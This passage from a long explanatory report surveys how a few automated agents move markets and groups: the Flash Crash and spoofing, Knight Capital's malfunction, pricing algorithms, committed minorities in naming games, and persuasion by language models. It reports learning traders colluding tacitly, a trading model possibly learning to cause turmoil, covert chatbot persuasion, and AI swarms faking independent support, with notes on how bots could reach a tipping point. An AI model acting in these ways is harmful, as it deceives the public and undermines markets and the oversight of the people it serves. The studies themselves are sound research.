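Many individual shares were still falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, went from about $40 to one cent and back within four minutes. Some of these sales came from ordinary investors who had placed orders to sell automatically if the price dropped, so the fall triggered more selling.

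### A dispute over the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the high-frequency accounts behaved differently during the fall. They compared the accounts' second-by-second purchases with changes in price and found almost the same relationship as on the previous three days, whereas the relationship for slower market makers changed. This is evidence against the idea that the fast firms panicked, but they may still have made the fall worse. A program that sells as prices drop may do little harm on a quiet day but a lot when few buyers are left. The test could also use only completed trades, so it could not detect firms cancelling their offers.

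In 2015 the US authorities proposed an additional cause. They charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with *spoofing*, which means placing orders you intend to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes how his software placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four ticks above the best ask, and moved them whenever the market moved, so that they were visible but unlikely to trade.

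On the day of the crash the software modified these orders more than 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts from them traded. The orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible offers to sell, while Sarao's share of trades was close to zero. A trader's share of market activity therefore depends on whether orders or trades are counted.

Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders, and agreed to pay more than $38 million. He also pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped the government identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). His admissions are strong evidence that he manipulated the market but much weaker evidence about what caused the crash, because he made them as part of a settlement and was in no special position to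 know the cause.

The official report did not mention spoofing, but that is weak evidence about whether any occurred. James Moser, who oversaw the CFTC's work on the report, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that investigators had the entire order book but did not look for spoofing.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, analysed the order book to the thousandth of a second. They found that sell orders far from the best price had built up in the hour before the crash, which fits Sarao's conduct. However, on the days they sampled, imbalances that deep in the book had little or no relationship with later price changes. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the sell program, in an already unsettled market, was enough to explain it. Experts working for the government had reached the opposite view about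 deep imbalances.

Timing also weakens the case against Sarao's orders. His software's orders left the book at 2:40 pm, about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall. Removing a quarter of the offers to sell should have relieved the pressure on prices, unless other traders had already withdrawn because of his orders. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, since nobody outside the trading firms knows which signals the firms' programs were using.

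Another explanation is that arbitrage between markets broke down. Normally, when an asset is cheaper in one market than in another, arbitrageurs buy it there and the prices converge. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, present what they call suggestive evidence of this breakdown, which would have left a large seller relying on the buyers in a single market. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. This explanation is compatible with the official account, because it explains why buyers were scarce when the program was selling.

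If the sell program caused the whole 5% fall, its leverage was at least 750 when measured by its share of accounts (one of more than 15,000), but only about 0.5 when measured by the 9% of volume it aimed to supply. The volume-based figure is more useful for judging how much selling a market can absorb.

### A faulty program that hurt its owner

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, had a much bigger malfunction on 1 August 2012 without causing a general crash. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on its trading servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. On that server, incoming orders activated a function that nobody had used for years, which kept sending orders to the market without recognising that earlier ones had been filled.

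In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It accidentally bought billions of dollars of some stocks and sold billions of others. It lost over $460 million getting out of these positions, which was more than it could afford, and a rival later took it over.

The fault moved prices. In 37 of the shares, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight made over half of the trades. But other traders could profit by selling to Knight when it paid too much and buying when it sold too cheaply, which increased Knight's losses. Like drivers who return to a road once congestion eases, these traders counteracted the original change, but they could not fully cancel the effect of so many orders.

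On the day of the Flash Crash, much of the market was already under strain, and a fall in the E-mini put pressure on hundreds of shares at once. Knight's program bought some shares and sold others, so it did not push the whole market in one direction. The size of a malfunction is therefore a poor guide to how far it will spread, which depends at least as much on whether other traders can and will take the opposite side.

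### When a faster seller raises everyone's prices

Speed can also affect prices in ordinary shops. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, argue that if some sellers can change their prices faster than others, all of them can end up charging more without agreeing to. In a simple example, two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing to supply. Each shop's sales equal 100 units minus twice its own price in pounds plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, each does best by charging £33.33.

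Now suppose one shop can change its price every hour and the other only once a week. The fast shop's best reply is a quarter of the sum of £100 and the slow shop's price, so it will add 25p for every £1 the slow shop adds. This makes raising prices less risky for the slow shop, because fewer customers will leave, and undercutting less attractive, because the fast shop will cut its price too.

| | Both set prices together | One shop reprices faster |
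|---|---|---|
| Slow shop's price | £33.33 | £35.71 |
| Fast shop's price | £33.33 | £33.93 |
| Slow shop's profit | £2,222 | £2,232 |
| Fast shop's profit | £2,222 | £2,302 |

Both prices rise, and both shops earn more at their customers' expense. The faster shop gains more but charges less than the other, so a shopper comparing them might think its software was keeping prices down. The slow shop has no reason to buy equally fast software if that would return both shops to £33.33.

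Brown and MacKay found the same ordering in hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large US online retailers. The retailers with the fastest pricing technology had the lowest prices, while the slowest, which changed prices about once a week, charged roughly 30% more for identical products. That gap could have other causes, such as more loyal customers at the slower retailers. To isolate the effect of the technology, Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the data and estimated that average prices were about 5% higher than they would have been if all five retailers had set prices at the same time.

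A study of German petrol stations gives less support to the idea that one fast seller is enough. Assad, Clark and colleagues looked at stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software, and found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted it. Petrol stations can all change prices several times a day, so the advantage in speed may have been too small for Brown and MacKay's mechanism to work. In any case, a small number of agents can be a large share of the sellers in a market, such as one shop out of two or a couple out of five.

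### Traders that learn

The programs in the Flash Crash followed rules that people had written. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates traders that learn their own rules by trial and error. Several of these programs received private information about an asset's value and learned to limit their trading on it, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative. Competition should have made them trade heavily until little profit remained. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

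They reached this result in two ways. When prices were fairly predictable, a program could detect when a rival traded too heavily and respond by trading heavily itself, so holding back became the better policy. When prices were noisy, the cause was a flaw in learning. If a heavy trade lost money through bad luck, the program rarely tried it again and so never learned that it was usually profitable. Programs with this flaw all traded too cautiously. A regulator looking for signs of coordination would find none in this case, because each program was making the same mistake separately. All the informed traders in the simulations were learning programs, so the results do not show what a few such programs would do among people.

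A different concern with language models is that many of them might trade in the same direction. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee used language models to repeat classic experiments on *herding*, in which traders copy earlier trades instead of relying on their own information. The models herded less than people had and mostly followed their private information, although they could be induced to herd when told to maximise profit and when herding was the best policy.

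Less copying should make bubbles less likely, but it does not prevent correlated trading. A hundred funds that give the same news to the same model may all sell at once without observing one another, just as identical driving agents crowded onto one road after receiving the same warning. The experiments avoided much of this risk by giving each trader separate information. Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) found that models in a simulated stock market followed their instructions even when this lost them money. Similar instructions could therefore also lead models to make the same trades, and varying the instructions could reduce this effect.

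Central banks treat this as a plausible risk, not something that has already happened. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of a few models could lead firms to take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also warned that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. When the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, three quarters were already using AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Those figures cover uses from fraud detection to customer service, so they are weak evidence about trading, and AI agents have become far more capable since then.

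## How many committed agents it takes to change a convention or an opinion

A *committed agent* promotes one option and never changes, whatever others do. Its influence comes from this persistence, whereas fast trading firms get theirs from reacting before anyone else. People can be committed too, but a program can repeat itself indefinitely at almost no cost.

The effect of an agent's commitment depends on whether it is trying to change a convention or an opinion. A *convention* is a practice that people gain from sharing, such as driving on the left or using the same name for a gadget. Even someone who prefers another name loses by being the only one to use it. People usually lose little by holding an *opinion* that others don't share, as when a voter favours a higher fuel tax that all the neighbours oppose.

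Once enough people have switched to a new convention, the rest have a reason to follow even if nobody has persuaded them that it is better. That reason is weaker for opinions, and sometimes absent, so the critical mass measured for a convention does not reliably predict how many committed agents it takes to change an opinion.

### The naming game

Researchers often study conventions with the *naming game*, a model in which the members of a group try to settle on one name for something by talking in pairs. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, used a version with two names, A and B. Each member knows A, B or both, and every conversation follows the same steps:

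1. A randomly chosen speaker says a name to a randomly chosen listener. A speaker who knows both names picks one at random.
2. If the listener already knows that name, both of them drop the other one.
3. If the listener doesn't know it, the listener adds it and now knows both.

Committed members know only A and never add B. Let *p* be their share of the group, and let *n*_A, *n*_B and *n*_AB be the shares of uncommitted members who know only A, only B, or both. In a very large group where anyone can meet anyone, these *mean-field* equations describe how the shares change:

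d*n*_A/d*t* = −*n*_A*n*_B + *n*_AB² + *n*_AB*n*_A + (3/2)*p* *n*_AB

d*n*_B/d*t* = −*n*_A*n*_B + *n*_AB² + *n*_AB*n*_B − *p* *n*_B

Each term counts one kind of meeting. In the first, a member who knows only A meets one who knows only B, and the listener ends up knowing both. In the second, two members who know both names meet and settle on whichever one the speaker says. In the third, a member who knows both meets one who knows a single name, which on balance increases the number who know only that name. The last terms cover the committed members, who teach A to people who know only B and get people who know both to drop B.

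Suppose that everyone except the committed members starts with B. Solving the equations gives the state in which the group settles:

| Committed share | Know only B | Know both | Uncommitted, know only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.6% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| Just below 9.79% | 65.0% | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| Just above 9.79% | 0% | 0% | Everyone else |

When almost everyone uses B, a person who has just picked up A will probably hear B in the next conversation and drop A again. But people who know both names say A half the time, so they also pass it on. With more committed members, more people know both names at any moment, and everyone else hears A more often. As long as committed members make up no more than 9.79% of the group, B can gain users as fast as it loses them while most of the group still uses it. Above that share, gains and losses balance only when everybody uses A. At the threshold, the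 equilibrium that favours B meets an unstable one and both disappear, as in the model of stubborn AI agents.

If the outcome is the share of members who know only B, leverage is about 3.6 just below the tipping point and about 10 just above it.

A finite group always adopts A eventually, because a long enough run of conversations that happen to favour A will carry it past the unstable point. When the share of committed agents is below the tipping point, the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group, so a large group will in practice never switch. Above the tipping point, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the size, so a group of a million takes about twice as long as a group of a thousand.

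### Ten groups and a photograph of a face

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on 194 people, recruited online and randomly assigned to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software randomly paired the members of a group and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for the face at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't, then moved on to a new partner. Players saw only their own choices, their partner's choices and their earnings so far, and didn't know how big the group was.

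Every group quickly settled on one name. The researchers then introduced a committed minority that used the same alternative name in every round. The paper calls these players confederates, while a later review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), describes them as computer bots. Either way, they followed a fixed rule, and participants met them only as anonymous partners.

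In the five groups where the minority was under 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name by the final round. In the other five groups, minorities of 25% to 27% won over 72% to 100% of the other players, and a minority of 31% won over all of them. In one pair of groups, one more committed player made the difference between failure and success.

The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point in this game probably lies between them. Ten groups are enough to show a sharp change but not to locate it precisely, especially as the groups had limited time. The game also isolated the incentive to match, because nobody had grown up with the old name or felt loyal to it. Centola and colleagues simulated players biased towards the established name and found that the minority had to be only slightly larger, but they stress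 that 25% is not a universal figure.

### Why memory matters

To explain the result, Centola and colleagues used a model in which each person remembers the last *M* names their partners used and plays the most common one. With a memory of about 12 rounds, the model fitted the participants' behaviour and correctly predicted 80% of their choices.

Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, worked out the mathematics of this model. Let *r* be the fraction of all plays that use the new name, and Φ(*r*) the chance that the new name fills more than half of a person's memory, with a tie counting as half. If *c* is the committed share, the group can only settle where

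*r* = *c* + (1 − *c*)Φ(*r*), which rearranges to *c* = (*r* − Φ(*r*)) ÷ (1 − Φ(*r*)).

The critical mass is the largest value that the second expression reaches while *r* is below one half. With a larger committed share, the group has no resting place in which the old name still dominates. For a memory of three, Φ(*r*) is 3*r*² − 2*r*³, the maximum comes at *r* = 1/4, and the critical mass is exactly one ninth. Other memory lengths give these values:

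| Encounters remembered | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Any committed share |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 100 | About 39% |

A person who remembers three encounters switches after two with committed players, which can easily happen by chance. Someone who remembers a hundred will hardly ever find by chance that most of them were with committed players, so the minority has to be much larger. With a memory of one, people copy whoever they met last, and any committed group wins in the end, though it may take a long time. If 1% of the population is committed, each person has to listen to about 70 others before half of the holdouts have switched.

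In simulations of groups with 20 to 100,000 members, Centola and colleagues found that group size had no significant effect on the critical mass, although chance makes the tipping point less sharp in small groups. Because the critical mass is a proportion of the group, changing a convention among a million people this way would take hundreds of thousands of committed agents.

That calculation assumes that everyone speaks equally often, as the players did. Online, a program can post far more than a person. If people respond to the last 12 messages they see, the outcome depends on the committed agents' share of messages. Agents that post ten times as often as people could then supply 24% of the messages while making up only about 3% of participants. This tactic would fail if readers noticed that the same few accounts kept repeating themselves, which the players in Centola's experiment could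 not do.

### No single threshold

The tipping point can be higher or lower in other versions of the naming game. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10% to 40% when some people are more committed than others. *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (Zhang, 2013) finds a lower tipping point in sparse networks, where each person has few contacts. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) reports that it also falls when the uncommitted members start out divided among many names. In *The Effects of Communication Burstiness on Consensus Formation and Tipping Points* (2016), the tipping point was considerably lower when committed agents spoke in bursts than when they spoke at an even rate.

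A sharp threshold seems to be a robust feature of the naming game. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, varied the game's rules across a continuous range and found a tipping point throughout. A different model may not have a threshold at 10%, or at all. In *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012), members on a grid responded to their neighbours. A committed minority of 1% lengthened the periods in which the group agreed with it, and the paper could not confirm that a minority needs 10% to have a significant effect.

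*Evolution of opinions on social networks* (2011) analyses the case where some defenders of the old convention are committed too. They may protect it less than one would expect, because while the old name dominates, they only say what nearly everyone else says anyway. If 10% of a group with a memory of 12 will never give up the old name, Wyse and Foxall's approach gives a critical mass of 25.5% for the new one, instead of 24.2%.

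Estimates from outside the laboratory vary even more. *Indirect tipping* collects figures ranging from 0.3% for some linguistic, political and social changes to between 30% and 40% for changes in the position of women in organisations' leadership. The lowest figures are especially hard to interpret, because a historical minority may have had money, authority or a better idea as well as persistence, and the change might have happened anyway. In Centola's experiment, the committed players had no more status or resources than anyone else.

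In the same paper's simulations, language-model agents played a naming game, and the critical mass needed to change a convention depended on which convention was replacing which. In a population running on a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Some changes happened without any committed agents, while others were impossible with any number of them.

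Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found a similar spread with four earlier models. The critical mass ranged from 2%, or one agent in a population of 48, to a 67% majority. The two competing names were single letters, and an agent with no history chose between them about equally often. After two rounds, however, agents began to lean towards one letter. For example, an agent that had seen one match or mismatch of each kind did not treat the two letters alike. These small leanings built up as agents met, until one letter was much harder to dislodge than the other.

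Thresholds differ between pairs of conventions, so a minority too small to replace one convention with another directly may succeed by first moving the population to a third. *Indirect tipping* found such routes, but fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate convention required less total commitment than the direct change. Bad timing could also leave the population stuck on the intermediate convention. The paper notes that the same method could move a group away from a harmful convention.

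None of these populations includes people, and Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat their agents as stand-ins for human participants. The threshold among people may well also depend on which two conventions are involved, since people find some words easier to remember or say than others. But nobody has yet run Centola's experiment in both directions with names that differ in appeal, so the size of the asymmetry among people is unknown.

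### An online argument with no people in it

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied opinions rather than conventions in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*. They simulated an online discussion among 200 "human-like" agents, each a language model given the stance and history of a real Reddit user. They then added 80 AI agents that always argued against the initial majority, and ran the discussion for 50 rounds.

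| Topic | View the AI agents promoted | Share holding it without them | Share holding it with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The same 80 agents had a large effect on opinion about capitalism and almost none on opinion about feminism. He and colleagues suggest that a strong consensus protects a group, but their figures do not fit this well. Without the AI agents, 89% of the group favoured capitalism and 80% favoured feminism, yet opinion moved more on capitalism. The difference may come from what the underlying model learned in training about how people argue over each subject.

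On abortion, the researchers also varied the number of AI agents. Five or 20 agents had no detectable effect, 40 (17% of all participants) had some, and 80 and 160 had progressively more. Eighty agents had a clear effect when they posted in every round, but almost none when they posted in every eighth round. When the 80 agents left after ten rounds, opinion mostly went back to where it would have been without them, but when they left after 30 rounds, the shift largely remained.

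A separate test added one AI agent to a group of 50 and varied how many members could see its posts. The share of the group that ended up against abortion was 10.4% when nobody saw the posts, 23.4% when half the group did, and 42.9% when everyone did. One agent that everyone saw, about 2% of participants, appears to have had more effect than 80 agents did in the larger group. An agent's visibility seems to matter more than the number of agents, although the comparison is indirect and the two groups differed in size. On a real platform, the ranking system largely determines who sees a post.

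Language models may be a poor guide to how people would respond. A model told to play a Reddit user may yield to a repeated argument that a real user would ignore, or keep a view that a real user would abandon. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* argues that biases in the models can distort simulated debates. Simulated users also read what the researchers show them, while real users can scroll past it or log off.

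### What happens when the listeners are people

Experiments on people show that AI can be very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for around 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

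Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's views 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

The AI's advantage came from writing more. The debaters wrote replies of about 54 words and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Bots that posted short comments at a human pace in a public thread would probably lose most of this advantage.

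*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI also outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments mostly measure acceptance, because the researchers have already arranged for people to receive the message.

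Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions. One group used, for eight weeks, a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

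Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. This is strong evidence that a chatbot's persuasiveness in an arranged conversation overstates its influence in everyday use. It is weaker evidence that people resist the covert arguments they encounter, because those who seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy would seldom have seen one.

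The open conversation, by contrast, reaches only people who agree to it. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. If 0.9% of a population had the conversation and each shifted by 21 points, the population average would move by about 0.2 points. That is less than the 1 point from covert argument, which reached everyone who used the chatbot. The comparison is rough, because the two numbers come from different studies and people who volunteer for a political argument may not be typical, but it suggests that a weak influence on a very large audience could matter more than a strong influence on a few volunteers.

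These results don't settle whether openness weakens persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing people a card before the conversation that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues tested. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect on how much the AI reduced their belief in conspiracy theories. Reading the actual instructions may make people more guarded than a general warning does, and suspicion may weaken arguments for a policy more than evidence about a factual claim.

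For a few agents to steer a large population, the people they persuade must also influence others. The experiments provide little evidence on this, because they mostly measure only the person in the conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. In its experiments with 3,996 Americans, AI could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, and a later correction reversed the rise. Conversations that argued against a conspiracy theory had a large beneficial effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards, while those that promoted one had little effect. If this holds outside the experiments, false beliefs created this way would spread less readily than the initial change in opinion suggests.

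### Bots and swarms on real platforms

Field studies of social bots began well before language models could hold a conversation. Chengcheng Shao and colleagues (2018) examined Twitter posts from around the 2016 US election. Accounts they classified as likely bots made up 6% of the sample but sent 31% of the posts linking to low-credibility articles. These figures do not measure how many people changed their minds. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) found that bots spread true and false news at about the same rate, and concluded that false news travelled further because people preferred to share it.

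In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues looked for effects on opinion by combining surveys of US Twitter users with records of which posts from a Russian influence campaign had reached their feeds in 2016. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of these users were strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting, though they couldn't rule out a small effect. People ran many of the campaign's accounts, so this is evidence about covert accounts in general more than about bots. It still illustrates how a campaign can post a great deal and mostly reach people who already agree with it.

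Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 that *AI swarms* could overcome some of these limits. These are groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to the replies they get. Older bots were often easy to detect because they posted the same text. A swarm could vary its wording and join different communities, making a position with little real support appear to have many independent supporters.

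Several writers doubt that persuasive AI has had much effect so far. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts that AI beats human experts in studies but finds no evidence of comparable influence outside them, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) makes a similar distinction between studies and real-world influence, and stresses that persuasive ability is hard to measure. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that it may be difficult to turn this ability into real influence.

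There have been many attempts to influence people with AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit and of influence operations using it to produce material in many languages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that US political campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. These examples show that people are using the tools, but not that the tools work.

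The lack of visible effects is only moderately reassuring, because opinion polls could not distinguish a 1-point shift from ordinary variation, and a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect. More importantly, a swarm would mainly try to change what people think everyone else believes, rather than to win arguments. This is closer to how Centola's committed players succeeded. The persuasion experiments don't test it, because each participant talks to one AI and sees no crowd.

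Apparent agreement should influence people most when they benefit from matching others, such as when choosing an app or deciding what language is acceptable in a forum. It should influence them less when they can privately disagree without consequences. Researchers could test this with consenting participants in a mock forum by separately varying the number of AI accounts and the number of people who see their posts. They could then ask participants what they believe and what they think the others believe.

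## How a few well-placed bots help people coordinate and cooperate

Committed agents change a group by insisting on one option. A bot can also help a group without favouring any option, by disrupting choices that keep its members from reaching a goal they already share. How well this works depends on the bot's *placement* (its position in the network of who can see or deal with whom) and on *useful randomness* (occasional moves that look like mistakes to the bot's neighbours but free a stuck group).

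### Stuck, although nobody can improve alone

In the colour-coordination game, each player occupies one position in a network and picks a colour. The group succeeds when no two linked players have the same colour. Players see only the colours of the people they are linked to.

Suppose there are six players and two colours. Ann and Ben are linked to each other, and each is also linked to two other people who have no further links. Ann and Ben are both red and the other four are blue, so the only clash is between Ann and Ben. If Ann turned blue, she would clash with two people instead of one, and the same goes for Ben. The other four have no clashes and no reason to move. Yet there would be no clashes at all if Ann turned blue and her two outer neighbours turned red.

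Now suppose Ann turns blue at random. If she reconsiders before anyone else moves, she will go back to red. But if one of her outer neighbours turns red first, blue becomes the better colour for Ann, the other neighbour turns red too, and the puzzle is solved. The random move works by giving somebody else a reason to change, so it has to last long enough for that person to respond.

Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random Choices can Facilitate the Solving of Collective Network Coloring Problems*, calculated how often this six-player network gets stuck. If everyone starts with a random colour and then always minimises their own clashes, the probability is 29/120, or 24%. If each player has a probability *r* of being a noisy one, who sometimes picks a colour at random whether or not they have a clash, the probability of getting stuck falls to about (29/120)(1 − *r*)⁶. If noisy players act randomly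 only when they have a clash, it is (29/120)(1 − *r*)², because only Ann or Ben can then break the deadlock. When *r* is 15%, these probabilities are 9% and 17%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from random moves by players who have no clash.

### Three bots in a network of 20

*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) tested whether a few bots could help people coordinate, using 4,000 people in 230 online sessions. Each network had 20 positions, a few with many links and most with few. Players had three colours to choose from, the fewest that made a solution possible. They had five minutes and could earn a bonus of up to $3, which shrank as time passed and was lost if they failed.

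In 30 sessions all the players were human. In the others, the researchers gave three positions to bots without telling the players. The bots chose a colour every 1.5 seconds. Some always picked the colour least common among their neighbours, while others picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers placed the bots in the three positions with the most links (central), the three with the fewest (peripheral), or at random. Each of the nine combinations of randomness and placement had 20 sessions.

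At 10% noise, each bot randomly changed colour about once every 22 seconds. If the change was a bad one, the bot would usually correct it at its next decision, 1.5 seconds later. People's median reaction time in a colour-matching test was 1.59 seconds, so neighbours had barely enough time to respond before the correction.

The P value in the table is the probability that, if the bots had no effect, the difference from the all-human sessions would be at least as large as the one observed.

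| Placement | Noise | Solved in five minutes | Median time (seconds) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bots | – | 67% | 232.4 | – |
| Central | 0% | 60% | 170.6 | 0.827 |
| Central | 10% | 85% | 103.1 | 0.015 |
| Central | 30% | 50% | 298.1 | 0.350 |
| Random | 0% | 45% | Over 300 | 0.257 |
| Random | 10% | 55% | 269.1 | 0.560 |
| Random | 30% | 50% | 297.3 | 0.362 |
| Peripheral | 0% | 50% | 267.2 | 0.517 |
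| Peripheral | 10% | 65% | 159.3 | 0.579 |
| Peripheral | 30% | 70% | 70.6 | 0.285 |

Central bots with 10% noise cut the median solution time by 55.6%. They held 15% of the positions, so their leverage (the percentage reduction divided by their percentage share of positions) was about 3.7. But central bots typically had six or more neighbours, compared with an average of 3.7, so they had roughly a quarter of the connections or more. Dividing by that share instead gives a leverage of about 2.3 at most.

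In another 20 sessions, the researchers replaced the bots with three central positions whose colours never changed and were known to fit a complete solution. These did about as well as the 10%-noise bots. The fixed positions resemble committed agents, but choosing their colours required knowing the whole network, whereas the noisy bots needed to know only their neighbours' colours. Simulations suggest that fixing three colours at random would have made 62% of such networks impossible to solve.

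### Effects on people who had no bot as a neighbour

Shirado and Christakis also measured how often people made *errant* moves, meaning moves that increased their own clashes. In all-human sessions, people made them at about 4% of opportunities. When bots with 10% noise held central positions, well-connected people made more errant moves and people at the edge of the network made fewer. Deadlocks like Ann and Ben's took up less time across the network, even between two people with no bot neighbours. This is the experiment's best evidence that the bots steered the group as well as filling their own three positions well.

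Central bots with no noise reduced the number of clashes but made deadlocks last longer, because people around them also became less willing to deviate. Bots with 30% noise unsettled everyone, including people at the edge. The noisier the bots were, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours, so people may dislike behaviour that helps their group.

In a follow-up, another 340 people played on the same 20 networks, again with 10%-noise bots in central positions, but the screen now marked which neighbours were bots. The reported solution time was 153.4 seconds, compared with 103.1 when the bots were unmarked. The difference was not statistically significant, but 20 sessions of each kind are too few to rule out that marking the bots removes a substantial part of their benefit.

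### How strong is the evidence?

Only one of the nine combinations differed significantly from the all-human sessions (P = 0.015). If bots had no effect, nine independent comparisons would still produce at least one P value below 0.05 about 37% of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat lower because all nine comparisons use the same control group. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.0056, and the result is not significant at that threshold.

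The medians are also unstable. Groups with peripheral bots and 30% noise had an even lower median time than those with the successful combination, but six of those 20 groups ran out of time and the overall difference was not significant. The 55.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much faster other groups would be.

A real effect still seems more likely than not. A single test across all conditions found that they differed (P = 0.024). Adjusting for the number of solutions each network had lowers the P value for centrally placed bots with 10% noise to 0.005, just within the corrected threshold. The all-human groups showed a similar pattern, succeeding most often when their best-connected members made an intermediate number of errant moves. The bots also appeared to help most in networks with few solutions, but that estimate is extremely imprecise.

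Later research has mostly extended the idea instead of repeating the experiment. Jones and colleagues simulated a two-colour version of the game, without human participants, on networks of 50 and 500 players. Groups got stuck with too little randomness and never settled with too much. Where players had about 20 neighbours each, randomness mostly did harm, because players already had enough information and each random move created many clashes. In networks of 500 players with about two neighbours each, the kind of noise that Shirado and Christakis used didn't work well at any level. The 10 percent noise level therefore can't be assumed to work in other networks.

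*Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* (Ueshima, Jones and Christakis, 2024) extended the approach to groups searching for ideas. Bots that imitate people may be less useful. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) describes a group-formation game in which bots trained on human behaviour adapted slowly, and mixed groups did worse than all-human or all-bot groups.

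Shirado and Christakis's players also had nothing to lose individually by deviating, since everyone's bonus depended on the whole network. Gächter (2017), in *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, notes that people in supply chains and large organisations often have local incentives as well. A factory manager whose pay depends on one plant's output may refuse to disrupt it, even if the disruption would help the company.

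### Bots that change who deals with whom

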